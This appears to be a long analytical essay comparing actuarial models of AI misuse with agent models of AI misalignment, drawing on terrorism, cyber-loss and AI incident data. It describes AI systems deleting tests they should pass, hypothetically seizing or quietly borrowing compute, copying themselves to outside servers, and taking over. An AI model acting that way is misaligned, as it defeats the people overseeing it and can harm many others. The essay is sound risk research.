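# Actuarial models of AI misuse and agent models of AI misalignment

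## Two pictures of severity and two ways of modelling it

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) commonly sort them by who or what is responsible. *Misuse* is harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to bring about: a criminal has a language model write malware, say, or a terrorist group gets its help with a pathogen. *Misalignment* is an AI system pursuing something that its developers and users did not intend, such as a coding agent that deletes the tests it was supposed to pass. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, separates the two by asking which actor has the bad intent, the human or the AI, on the grounds that the remedies differ. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.)

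These definitions don't determine how bad either kind of event can get, but writers tend to picture misuse as many small incidents and a few enormous ones, and misalignment as having only two outcomes. Either people keep control of their AI systems and little happens, or they lose control and nearly everything else with it. Work on misuse often starts from records of past attacks, while work on misalignment often starts from theories about an idealized agent with a goal. The contrast in severity may therefore come more from these methods than from the hazards themselves.

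### Tails, peaks and the odds of getting worse

A *severity distribution* assigns a probability to each possible size of harm from an event. Under an exponential distribution, each fixed increase in size (another thousand deaths, for instance) cuts the probability of harm at least that large by the same fraction, so very large harms soon have negligible probability. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of exceeding a given size falls more slowly, as the size grows, than under any exponential distribution.

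The best-known heavy tail is the *power law*, in which each tenfold increase in size makes events rarer by the same factor. Its density is proportional to x^(-α), where x is the size of the harm and α is the *tail exponent*. A smaller α means a heavier tail. Integrating the density gives the probability that harm exceeds x, which is proportional to x^(-(α-1)). With α = 2, events above 1,000 deaths are ten times as common as events above 10,000 and a hundred times as common as events above 100,000.

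A *bimodal* distribution has two peaks. In the all-or-nothing picture of misalignment, one peak sits near no harm and the other near total loss, with little between them.

The two pictures differ in *conditional exceedance*, the probability that harm passes a higher threshold given that it has already passed a lower one. Under a power law with α = 2, an event that has killed a tenth of humanity has a 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone. (Deaths cannot exceed the world's population, so the calculation counts everything beyond that point as extinction.) The chance falls to 1 in 100 with α = 3 and rises to nearly 1 in 3 with α = 1.5. Under the all-or-nothing picture it is near 1, because very few events have severities between the lower peak and the upper one. Conditional exceedance does not depend on how often events occur, and it can distinguish two hazards that are equally likely to kill a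 tenth of humanity but differ tenfold in their chance of killing everyone.

Tamay, in *Ragnarök Question Series*, put questions of this form to users of the forecasting platform Metaculus. In 2024 the crowd gave a 65% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurred, would reduce the human population by 95% or more, compared with 8% for a biological catastrophe. If a catastrophe is defined as the loss of at least a tenth of the population, a power law with α = 2 predicts about 10%, which is close to the biological forecast and far below the AI one. The AI forecast is uncertain, though. Another snapshot of the same question, in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), has it at 45%, with a range from 13% to 86%. The question's wording also doesn't separate misalignment from other ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe.

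### Who holds each picture

The heavy-tailed picture of misuse comes largely from research on terrorism and cyber losses. Statisticians have fitted power laws to records of both, and much AI misuse looks like the same activities with better tools. Writers who apply the idea directly to AI do not always limit it to misuse. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), on insurance for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), warns that losses could become heavy-tailed. Diversification would then stop protecting the insurer, since a single loss could dwarf all the others and each new policy would add exposure to catastrophe faster than it added premium. The paper's examples range from an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy to loss of control over misaligned systems. *Long-Tailed and Thin-Tailed Distributions*, an appendix to the textbook AI Safety Book, likewise applies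 the language of tails to AI risk in general.

The all-or-nothing picture of misalignment is easier to find stated explicitly, sometimes by people who reject it. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction*, an online essay, describes a simplified story that circulates on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place. In the story, somebody builds an incredibly powerful AI. If alignment hasn't been solved by then, everyone dies, and if it has, something close to utopia follows. Probability therefore peaks near 0% and near 100% on a scale of how much value the future holds. The essay puts far more probability in the middle, based on the expectation that AI power will rise more gradually and that humans and AI systems will trade more.

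*Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the reasoning behind the lower peak from public debate and attributes it to 12 speakers. They argue that a very capable system with the wrong goals would develop subgoals such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, and would displace humans because most possible goals have no place for them. *But why would the AI kill us?* defends the harshest version, in which an AI that was merely indifferent to humanity would still destroy all sentient life that began on Earth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), named after the slang for one's probability of an AI catastrophe, builds similar forks into an economic model, such as whether transformative AI arrives, whether it takes over, and whether its goals match ours. Modelling the outcome as a series of yes-or-no branches leaves little room for medium-sized disasters.

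Levin, writing on LessWrong, calls his expectation "sharply bimodal". He gives a 29% chance to extinction or something close to it, 8% to a superintelligence killing between 1% and 99% of people, and 63% to its killing fewer than 1%. These figures imply that if deaths pass 1%, there is a 78% chance that everyone or nearly everyone dies. Under a power law with α = 2, that chance would be about 1%.

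Levin was answering Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, in which Ryan Greenblatt reasons from what misaligned AI systems might want and reaches a less stark conclusion. He argues that keeping humans alive would require very little of a system that had taken over, so even a faint motive to do so might be enough, though the takeover itself could still kill many people. He guesses that, given a takeover, about half of all living people die in expectation and extinction is about 25% likely. In the other 75% of cases, roughly a third of people die on average, so many outcomes fall between few deaths and extinction.

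No single author seems to compare the two pictures of severity, heavy-tailed for misuse and all-or-nothing for misalignment. The contrast is a pattern across two literatures, which makes it easier to overstate than a claim made by one author.

### Counting losses and deriving choices

An *actuarial model* uses records of past losses to estimate how often losses occur and how large they are. Suppose an insurer's records show 1,000 attempted break-ins a year on its clients' computers, of which 2% succeed, causing 20 losses a year. Suppose every loss is at least $100,000 and sizes above that follow a power law with α = 2. Two of the 20 losses will then exceed $1 million in a typical year, and a loss above $100 million should occur about once in fifty years. The method is attractive because the insurer can compute that last figure without ever having seen such a loss, but the figure is reliable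 only if the power law still holds for losses that large.

Models of AI misuse have this structure. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compute the expected yearly harm from each attack pathway as N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. AI's contribution is the total with AI minus the total without it. Severity enters only through the average h, and averages can mislead when the tail is heavy. At α = 2, each tenfold range of harm sizes adds the same amount to the average, so the average is infinite unless harm has an upper limit.

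An *agent model* derives behaviour from an agent's goals, beliefs and options. For example, an AI system might have the goal of running as many calculations as possible and control one data centre, which is worth 1 unit to it. It believes that seizing every data centre on Earth would be worth 1,000 units, and that a failed attempt would get it shut down, worth 0. The system behaves perfectly unless its chance of success is above 0.1%, in which case it tries to seize every data centre.

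The two-peaked result follows from the list of options. If the system also had a third option, such as quietly borrowing some extra servers, that was worth 3 units if nobody noticed and carried a 10% risk of shutdown, its expected value would be 2.7. That is better than behaving, so the system would borrow servers whenever its chance of a full seizure was below 0.27%, and the model would now produce small harms too. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), an agent-based argument about power-seeking (acquiring resources or options that would serve a wide range of goals), allows for such cases. A laboratory might notice an AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shut the system down. A system that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers would be much harder to remove.

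An agent model alone doesn't yield a severity distribution. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) derives conditions under which catastrophe is possible even for systems that have passed a wide class of alignment tests, but points out that calculating the probability of catastrophe would require a prior over the goals a system might end up with, which the model lacks. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, observe that theories of misspecified goals typically don't distinguish suboptimal outcomes from catastrophic ones. Anyone who derives a two-peaked distribution from such a theory has added a judgement about how often each case arises.

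Another difference is that an actuarial model counts many events by many actors, while an agent model usually follows one agent in one world. This can change the shape of the severity distribution even when the underlying events are alike. A single cyberattack is close to all-or-nothing for the attacker. In the model of Anterola and colleagues, every phase of a sequential attack has to succeed, so an attack with five phases, each 80% likely to work, succeeds about a third of the time and otherwise achieves nothing. Losses across many attacks look graded because targets differ in size and attackers differ in skill. A model of one attacker against one target would therefore show two peaks, one for failure and one for success. Pooling thousands of misaligned systems with different goals and different amounts of power might well produce a distribution that slopes gradually instead.

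### Three explanations of the contrast

The hypothesis to test is that the two severity distributions differ because the modelling methods differ. The heavy tail for misuse would then come from pooling varied events in an actuarial model, and the two peaks for misalignment from following a single optimizer to its best option in an agent model. If so, applying an agent model to misuse and an actuarial model to misalignment should swap the distributions' shapes, or at least make them more alike.

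The strong form of the hypothesis, that counting events always produces a slope and modelling agents always produces two peaks, already has counterexamples. Greenblatt reasons about agents and gets a graded answer. Levin supports his two peaks with a record of losses. He notes that most airliner accidents kill nobody, and about half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of impact speeds and angles produces forces that kill around half the passengers. The weaker claim that each method tends towards one shape still stands.

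A rival explanation is that the hazards differ in their causes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that autonomous misalignment and harmful human use need not share causes or call for the same safeguards. A difference in causes could produce a difference in severity. Most people who do harm want something well short of everyone's death. An extortionist, for example, needs a functioning economy in which to spend the ransom. An AI system with no stake in human survival has no such reason to limit the harm.

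Levin adds that defences such as hospitals, armies and power grids limit damage until they fail, after which it climbs steeply. But his examples are pandemics and genocides, which weakens the argument as an explanation of the contrast. If defences fail in this way, the severity distribution for an engineered pandemic released by a human group should also have two peaks.

The third explanation is that the categories were defined in a way that made them differ in severity. According to *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a catastrophe from misuse of AGI seems to depend on the AGI being aligned enough for its operators to control it. Suppose a would-be dictator plans to do harm with an AI, but loses control of it, and it kills millions of people he did not mean to kill. A commenter on the forum post *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* classes such a case as an accident,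 since the dictator's intentions make no difference once he cannot carry them out. Under that rule, uncontrolled disasters count as misalignment. If people also treat the small failures of AI systems as ordinary software faults, only the severe cases are still counted as misalignment, and the all-or-nothing picture results partly from how cases are classified.

Some work sorts AI risks differently. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts using a list of 24 risks. One entry, "dangerous capabilities", covers harm that could result from misuse, misalignment or accident, and they acknowledge that it overlaps with their entry for weapons and cyberattacks. Richard Ngo, in the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, proposes studying "misaligned coalitions" of humans and AI systems that try to grab power illegitimately, a category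 that does not fit the usual division between misuse and misalignment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks by cause and rates their severity separately. This counts against the filing explanation, because it shows that the usual categories need not imply a level of severity.

### Swapping the methods

Misuse and misalignment can each be modelled with records or with agents, which gives four combinations. The familiar ones are misuse with records and misalignment with agents, but the argument depends mostly on misuse with agents and misalignment with records.

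| | Actuarial model | Agent model |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | All three explanations predict a heavy tail. Two peaks here would count against both method and causes. | Method predicts two peaks. Causes predict a graded result, because most attackers have limited aims. Categories predict two peaks only after cases of lost control move back into misuse. |
| Misalignment | Method predicts a heavy tail like that of misuse. Causes predict a gap above the small failures. Categories predict a shape that changes with the rule for what counts as misalignment. | All three explanations predict two peaks. A well-filled middle would count against both method and causes. |

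The lower-left cell has a built-in bias because no record can contain an extinction. Nobody would be left to keep the record, and past AI systems have had too little power to cause an extinction. A smooth slope of small and medium failures would therefore be only weak evidence that the upper peak is missing, while a clear gap in the record would be more informative.

In the upper-right cell, the modeller risks deciding the answer in advance through the choice of the attacker's goals. An attacker who wants a ransom will produce graded harm, while one who wants everyone dead will produce something closer to two peaks, so a fair test has to vary the goals over the range that real attackers have. Testing the filing explanation means moving the mixed cases from one category to the other in every cell and seeing whether the shapes change. Each explanation could also account for part of the contrast.

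The two literatures divide by method in some places. Anterola and colleagues use expected harm for cyber and biological misuse. For automated AI research, which they think could worsen loss of control and other misalignment-related risks, they instead set a threshold on the pace of AI progress and model no harm pathways.

Some work doesn't follow this division. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, studies misuse without incident records. He writes scenarios and scores their likelihood and severity from 1 to 10, by his own account on intuition. They include permanent global totalitarianism, which is as all-or-nothing as an AI takeover. Conversely, Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, uses reference classes, meaning groups of comparable past cases, to set starting probabilities for an AI takeover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025)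 treats misalignment as one more source of accidents and gives a mid-sized example, in which a model copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

Even the actuarial models of misuse rely on judgement. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) takes its baseline from threat intelligence and historical cases, but its estimates of AI's effect come from nine cybersecurity experts, who considered one attack scenario, and from language models simulating experts at larger scale. The experts' estimates varied far more for quantities, such as the damage from an attack, than for probabilities of success. Anterola and colleagues describe all the parameter values in their cyber calculation as their own illustrative priors.

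## Records of terrorist attacks and cyber losses

The usual picture of misuse is based on records of terrorism and cyber losses, which have heavy tails. Estimating how heavy these tails are takes some care, and the answer might change once attackers have better tools.

### How to fit a power law

A power law seldom describes a whole record. Most terrorist attacks kill few people or none, and the frequencies of these small events follow some other pattern. So the first step is to choose a lower cutoff, x_min, and fit only the events at least that large. Above the cutoff the density is

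p(x) = ((α - 1) / x_min) × (x / x_min)^(-α)

and the probability that an event reaches size x or more is (x / x_min)^(-(α-1)).

The standard way to estimate α is maximum likelihood, which picks the value that would have made the observed sizes most probable. For n events with sizes x_1 to x_n, it gives

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min).

Suppose that five attacks killed 10, 12, 16, 25 and 80 people, and that the cutoff is 10. The logarithms add up to 3.65, so α is about 2.4. If the last attack had killed 800 people, they would add up to 5.95 and α would be about 1.8. In a small sample, one event can matter a great deal. (Deaths come in whole numbers, so careful studies use a discrete version of the formula, which gives almost the same answer when the cutoff is 10 or more.)

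Researchers often fit a power law by plotting size against frequency on logarithmic axes and drawing the best straight line through the points. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, warn that this gives biased estimates and prefer maximum likelihood. To find the cutoff, they try a range of values and fit α separately for each. A cutoff that is too low includes small events that don't follow the power law, while one that is too high discards useful data. They keep the cutoff that minimises the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the data and that of the fitted law.

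This procedure returns a power law whatever the data look like, so the fit needs a test. The usual test simulates many data sets from the fitted power law, refits each one, and counts how often the simulated data lie further from their own fit than the real data lie from theirs. If that happens less than 10% of the time, the power law is a poor description. Passing the test only makes the power law plausible, because another heavy-tailed distribution may fit just as well. The most common alternative is the *lognormal*, under which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. A lognormal can stay close to a power law over a few factors of ten and then fall off faster, which makes the largest events much rarer. A likelihood ratio test compares how probable the data are under each distribution and checks whether the difference is bigger than chance would produce.

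The last step is to *bootstrap* the estimate. The statistician draws events at random from the record, with replacement, to make a new record of the same length, in which some events appear more than once and others not at all. Refitting the model to thousands of such records shows how much the estimate depends on which few large events happened to occur.

### Deaths from terrorism

Clauset and colleagues analysed a database of more than 28,000 terrorist attacks since 1968, of which 9,101 had killed somebody. The average deadly attack killed about four people, and the worst, the attack on New York on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749. (The database counts the attacks of that day as three events.) For attacks with at least 12 deaths, they estimated α = 2.38, with a standard error of 0.06. The tail stayed heavy when they split the record by period or by weapon, though α varied. They also tried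 to predict the deaths in each attack with a regression on national characteristics, such as income and type of government, that an earlier researcher had used to predict how many attacks a country suffers. The regression never predicted as many as ten deaths from a single attack, so a good model of how often attacks happen may still be useless for predicting their size.

In *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) examined whether the record should have led people to expect an attack like 9/11. They used a later version of the database, with 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, of which 994 killed at least 10 people. They removed the New York attack from the data, so the largest remaining attack was a truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, that killed about 500 people. They then estimated the chance of at least one attack as deadly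 as the New York one in those 40 years.

The core of the calculation is short. With α = 2.4 and a cutoff of 10, the chance that an attack above the cutoff kills at least 2,749 people is

(2,749 / 10)^(-1.4) ≈ 0.0004.

The chance that at least one of 994 attacks does so is 1 - (1 - 0.000385)^994, or about 0.32. At this α, each tenfold rise in deaths makes attacks about 25 times rarer, so 994 attacks should include about 40 with at least 100 deaths. They should also include between one and two with at least 1,000 deaths, and the database has one.

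Clauset and Woodard get a 90% interval of 0.20 to 0.41 from 10,000 bootstraps with the same cutoff, so the simple figure of 0.32 sits comfortably inside it. But that interval takes both the cutoff and the power law itself for granted. Their results change when they relax either assumption:

| Tail model | Chance of an attack as deadly as 9/11, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, cutoff fixed at 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
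| Power law, cutoff estimated afresh in each bootstrap | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Lognormal | 11% | 6–17% |

A stretched exponential is another heavy-tailed distribution that eventually falls faster than any power law. The data don't show which model is right. Clauset and colleagues had rejected the lognormal in 2007, but on the later data it fits very slightly better than the power law, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Global Terrorism Database, a second source, doesn't help much. Its best-fitting α is 2.91, but the power law fails the test there, possibly because people report death tolls in round numbers such as 100 or 200. The estimated chance of a 9/11-sized attack in that database is 53%, with an interval from 12% to 85%.

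The paper's conclusion that 9/11 was not a statistical outlier still holds, because every model gives a chance well above 1% of an attack at least that large. The choice of model matters more for larger attacks. At 2,749 deaths, the power law gives about three times the lognormal's probability, and the ratio grows with the number of deaths.

Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another attack that size between 2012 and 2021. They put it at 19% to 46%, depending on the tail model, if deadly attacks continued at their 2007 rate of about 2,000 a year. At 10,000 attacks a year, with the same severity distribution, the chance rose to between 64% and 94%. If AI only allowed more people to mount the usual kinds of attack, the danger would grow in this way, and the historical tail would remain a decent guide to severity. If AI also made attacks deadlier, whether the tail kept its shape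 would depend on what produces it.

### What might produce the tail

Clauset and colleagues suggest a model in which longer planning makes an attack potentially more harmful but less likely to happen. They assume that the potential harm grows exponentially with planning time, since extra work adds most to a plan that is already well developed. The number of surviving plans shrinks exponentially, because the police may arrest the planners or the planners may give up. Their examples are the 9/11 attacks, which had apparently been in planning since 1996, and the attempted bombings in London on 21 July 2005, which seem to have been a hurried copy of the bombings two weeks earlier. None of the main charges exploded in the 21 July attempt.

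Let harm after planning time t be e^(λt), and let the share of plans that survive that long be e^(-κt). A plan reaches harm x when t = ln(x)/λ. The share of attacks at least that harmful is then e^(-κ ln(x)/λ), which equals x^(-κ/λ). This is a power law with

α = 1 + κ/λ.

(The equations in the 2007 paper attach the two rates the other way round. Read literally, they would make the tail lighter when harm grows faster, which is the opposite of what the verbal argument implies, so the version here follows the words.)

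An α of 2.4 requires κ/λ = 1.4. If AI doubles λ, perhaps by answering technical questions that used to delay a group for months, and κ stays the same, the ratio falls to 0.7 and α to 1.7. Attacks then become only 5 times rarer with each tenfold rise in deaths. Among 994 attacks with at least 10 deaths, the expected number at least as deadly as 9/11 rises from 0.4 to about 20.

The average is even less stable, because at α = 1.7 it is infinite unless harm has an upper limit. If deaths are capped at a world population of 8 billion, the average attack above the cutoff kills 35 people at α = 2.4 and roughly 16,000 at α = 1.7. About 99% of the 16,000 comes from attacks with more than 2,749 deaths, for which nobody has any data. An expected-harm calculation like that of Anterola and colleagues would then depend almost entirely on the limit the modeller chose.

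Nobody has measured κ or λ, so the doubling is only an illustration, and AI could also change κ. If the police used AI too and plots failed twice as fast, α would return to 2.4. The type of weapon also limits how many people an attack can harm. The worst knife attack in the database killed or injured 107 people, and better planning advice would probably not raise that number much.

The records contain one weak hint that technology makes the tail heavier. In *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism*, an earlier study of the same database, Clauset and Young counted deaths and injuries together and found α = 1.71 in the G7 countries and 2.5 elsewhere. They suggested that industrialisation might give small groups more destructive power. But when Clauset and colleagues repeated the comparison with the 30 members of the OECD, a larger group of mostly rich countries, α was 2.02. Eight of the 30 accounted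 for 84% of the attacks, which suggested to them that politics played a large part.

*A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (Clauset and Wiegel, 2009) instead starts from the size of terrorist groups, building on earlier work by Neil Johnson and colleagues. In the model, a large, fixed pool of radicalised people form cells. Two cells merge at a rate proportional to the product of their sizes, because that is the number of possible contacts between their members. Occasionally a cell breaks up into individuals, who can then join new cells. In the long run, the number of cells with k members becomes proportional to k^(-5/2). If every cell is equally likely to attack, and the harm it does is proportional to its size, the severity of attacks follows a power law with α = 2.5. This exponent doesn't depend on how the chance of breaking up varies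 with a cell's size, so Clauset and Wiegel doubt that breaking up cells would by itself make severe attacks rarer in the long run.

Both models come close to the historical α of about 2.4, but they have different implications for AI, and the historical value isn't enough to determine which to expect. In the merging model, a tool that made every cell ten times as deadly would leave α at 2.5. Attacks above any given size in the tail would become about 32 times as common, but the proportion of them that exceeded some larger size would stay the same. The tail would get heavier only if the tool helped large cells more than small ones. For instance, if harm grew with the square of a cell's size, α would be 1.75. In the planning model, by contrast, faster planning changes α.

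The planning model fits slightly better, because it allows the two rates to differ between weapons, and α does differ. Counting injuries as well as deaths, Clauset and colleagues found an α of 1.9 for fire and 2.5 for explosives, whereas the simple merging model gives 2.5 for every weapon. But there is no direct evidence for either model. Clauset and Wiegel acknowledge that nobody has tested whether harm is proportional to the size of a cell, and that the data to test it may not exist.

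### Cyberattacks and data breaches

Cyber losses have even heavier tails than terrorism, at least in the units researchers have been able to count. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) measured data breaches by the number of people whose identities were exposed. The probability that a breach exposed at least V identities fell as V^(-0.7), which means α = 1.7. With a tail this heavy, the total number of identities exposed grows faster than the length of the record, because a longer record is likely to include a breach bigger than all the earlier ones. Doubling the length of the record typically multiplies the total by about 2.7.

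They explain the exponent by the sizes of organisations, not by the behaviour of attackers. By Zipf's law, the number of organisations above a given size is roughly proportional to 1 over that size. They found that the largest possible breach grows as the organisation's size to the power 1.3. Together these give an exponent of 1/1.3, or about 0.77, which is close to the 0.7 in the data. On this account, the tail is heavy because a few organisations hold enormous numbers of records, and AI that helped hackers break into more organisations would increase the number of breaches without much changing the distribution of their sizes.

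The size of a breach is limited by the number of identities that exist. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) puts this maximum at tens of billions, counting each person's separate accounts, and notes that breaches of more than a billion had already happened. For hacks since 2014, a lognormal and a power law with an upper limit both fit well, and the data were not enough to choose between them. The study also found that the frequency of breaches above a million identities had grown significantly faster than that of breaches above 10,000. The severity distribution was therefore already changing before language models were in wide use, which makes it harder to treat the past as a stable baseline and attribute later changes to AI.

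The newest fit, in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026), uses insurance claims to estimate how often cyber catastrophes occur. The list of known catastrophes had only four events from 2020 to 2024, so Henderson and colleagues added smaller events of the same type, called kittens. They used a language model to read the claims and pick out those with a common cause, which produced more than 150 events with at least two victims each. Claims show what the insurer owes, not the whole economic loss, so they measured an event's size by the number of organisations that claimed, adjusted for years with fewer claims.

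The estimated α was 1.74, so an event ten times larger is about 5.5 times rarer. The power law passed the test easily. A lognormal and a power law with a gradual cutoff both fitted slightly better, but not significantly. Henderson and colleagues used the pure power law because they were looking for a worst case. They estimate that an event 100 times the size of the largest in their data, a mass theft in 2023 through the file-transfer program MOVEit, should happen about once in 206 years and cost around $200 billion. They think the insurance industry could bear that loss, as it has coped with natural disasters of that size.

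That figure of 206 years is unreliable, since its standard deviation across the bootstraps is 621 years. The fit also implies that an event ten times the size of MOVEit should occur about once in 28 years, but a historical catalogue contains nine events in 28 years that cost at least $10 billion, ten times the usual estimate for MOVEit. Henderson and colleagues reply that most of the losses in the catalogue date from 1998 to 2004, and that the number of victims is only a rough guide to cost. Both points are fair, but the first implies that the distribution has changed within a generation.

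The exponent also depends on how cost grows with the number of victims. If cost rose with the square root of that number, α for cost would be about 2.5 and the average cost would be finite. The true relationship is probably between that and strict proportion, since the paper cites evidence that the cost per stolen record falls as breaches get larger. An α of 1.7 for identities or victims therefore does not imply that financial losses have an infinite mean.

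One of the four catastrophes in the data, the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, was an accident caused by a faulty update to security software. It ranked third by number of victims. Many organisations depended on the same product, so a mistake in it could reach them as easily as an attack could. The outage shows that a heavy-tailed record can include large harms that no malicious person caused, so a heavy tail alone doesn't identify misuse. One case doesn't prove, however, that accidents and attacks have the same severity distribution.

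### Extending the curve to extinction

People who worry about the worst kinds of misuse need probabilities for events far larger than any in these records. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, get one by extending a power law, in a calculation that they themselves call naive. They take α = 1.5 for terrorism with chemical and biological weapons. The chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is then

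(5,000,000,000)^(-0.5) ≈ 0.000014,

or 1 in 70,000. They assume one attack a year, and a 10% chance that an attack on that scale would eventually lead to extinction. Multiplying these together gives an annual risk of about 1.4 in a million. A similar calculation for biological warfare, based on the sizes of wars from 1820 to 1997, gives 5 in 10 million.

The exponent is the weakest part of this estimate. Clauset and colleagues also found α = 1.5 for chemical and biological attacks, but from a sample of 19, with a standard error of 0.2. Raising α by one standard error changes the probability from 1 in 70,000 to 1 in 6 million, and lowering it by one changes it to 1 in 800. Clauset and Young had earlier found an α of 1.8 for the same category, which would make the probability 1 in 57 million.

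Those 19 attacks aren't really evidence about pandemics either. The fit combines injuries with deaths, and the largest event is the Aum Shinrikyo cult's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. The database lists 5,012 casualties for it, which Clauset and colleagues call too high, and only about a dozen people died. Sarin doesn't spread from person to person, so it is hard to see why injuries from a gas should follow the same curve as deaths from a contagious disease.

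The assumed rate of one attack a year is also high. Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that the incidents it is based on include hoaxes and threats, and that only one of 42 recorded bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 killed anybody. In that attack, anthrax spores mailed in the United States in 2001 killed five people. *From pandemics to preparedness*, a review of biological threats, reports 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents from 1970 to 2019. The power law describes attacks that hurt at least one person, so the rate should count only those. The database has 19 over about 38 years, or one every two years, which would halve the estimate.

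This calculation also extrapolates much further than the 9/11 one. The 9/11 calculation extrapolated from about 500 deaths to 2,749, and the rival models' estimates already differed by a factor of three. This one extrapolates from 5,000 casualties to 5 billion deaths, a million times the largest event in the sample. A record of this kind would look the same even if the probability fell to almost nothing at around 100,000 deaths and then rose again near the top of that range, because a pathogen that gets past every defence might go on to kill nearly everyone.

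Millett and Snyder-Beattie don't apply the power law to the largest attacks either. With α = 1.5, an attack that had killed 5 billion people would have an 85% chance of killing at least 7 billion, the figure they use for the world's population. They instead put the chance of extinction from such an attack at 10%. This is sensible, because they list good reasons why a disease would be unlikely to kill everyone, such as remote populations and rare genetic resistance. But their conditional exceedance at the very top, where the two pictures of severity differ most, therefore rests on judgement rather than measurement.

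These objections don't show that the estimate is too high. Millett and Snyder-Beattie regard it as conservative, because historical data leave out the main source of future risk, technology that makes advanced weapons easier to build. They also report an informal survey at a 2008 conference, in which the median estimate was a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100. The power law for terrorism gives about 0.014% per century, less than a hundredth of that. Millett and Snyder-Beattie ask readers to treat all these numbers as rough guesses, and their argument for spending more on biosecurity depends only on the order of magnitude. The power law is a reasonable starting point, but it adds very little evidence.

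### How much of the tail belongs to AI

None of these studies has a category for attacks that used AI. The terrorism data in the main fits end in 2007, long before a chatbot could have helped anyone plan an attack. The insurance claims end in 2024 and do not record the attackers' tools. Statisticians have measured the severity of harm that people caused mostly or entirely without AI, and the heavy tail of AI misuse is an inference from those measurements.

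It is reasonable to infer, at least qualitatively, that harm from AI misuse will also be heavy-tailed. The tail stayed heavy across four decades of terrorism with very different weapons, and data breaches have a heavy tail too, although they do a different kind of harm. If AI is another tool for the same sorts of people, we should expect small incidents to greatly outnumber large ones, and the large ones to account for much of the damage. All three explanations of the contrast between misuse and misalignment predicted a heavy tail here, so finding one doesn't favour any of them.

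Applying the exponent α = 2.4 to AI-assisted attacks assumes either that AI doesn't change the balance between planning and detection, or that the merging model is right and the balance doesn't affect the exponent. The records also contain only the attacks that took place, and Clauset and Woodard point out that their probabilities are conditional on past efforts to prevent attacks. If a lack of expertise used to stop the most ambitious plans, those plans are missing from the data, and removing that obstacle could add large events that no fit would have predicted. Attackers may also adapt to the defences they meet.

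Fifty AI-assisted attacks that had each killed at least 10 people would be enough to tell a power-law exponent α of 2.4 from one of 1.7. The standard error of α is roughly (α - 1)/√n for n events above the cutoff, which is about 0.2 in this case. Cyber insurers already handle thousands of claims and could collect a comparable record much sooner if they began to note which attackers had used AI.

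## Incident records applied to misaligned systems

Nobody has kept a record of misaligned AI systems comparable to the long records of terrorist attacks and data breaches. An actuary estimating the severity of misalignment would have to start from general lists of AI incidents.

### What the databases contain

The best-known list is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of mostly news reports to which anyone can submit a case. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to classify each reported incident by type of risk and rate its harm. The Initiative says the model agrees with a consensus of experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. As of 10 June 2026, the data included 1,498 incidents, of which the model had filed 567 under "malicious actors" and 314 under "AI system safety, failures, and limitations" (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026,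 *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*). These categories appear to correspond to misuse and misalignment, which would give an actuary a few hundred cases of each.

Most of the 314 incidents have little to do with misalignment. One is a 2018 accident that harmed warehouse workers. Another, from the same year, harmed aeroplane passengers and crew. It appears to be the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which 346 people died after flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor. The software worked as designed, but with the wrong data. An older classification on the AI Incident Database website puts 261 of 988 incidents under system safety, and 253 of those under "lack of capability or robustness", meaning that the system didn't do its job reliably. That leaves eight for the rest of the domain, which includes AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones. If the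 proportion was the same in June 2026, only about ten of the 314 incidents could be misalignment.

The older classification also has few incidents of the most dangerous kinds of misuse, and the database as a whole mainly records scams and faulty products. Of the 283 incidents the classification lists under malicious actors, 193 were fraud or manipulation and 84 were disinformation or surveillance, which leaves six for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm.

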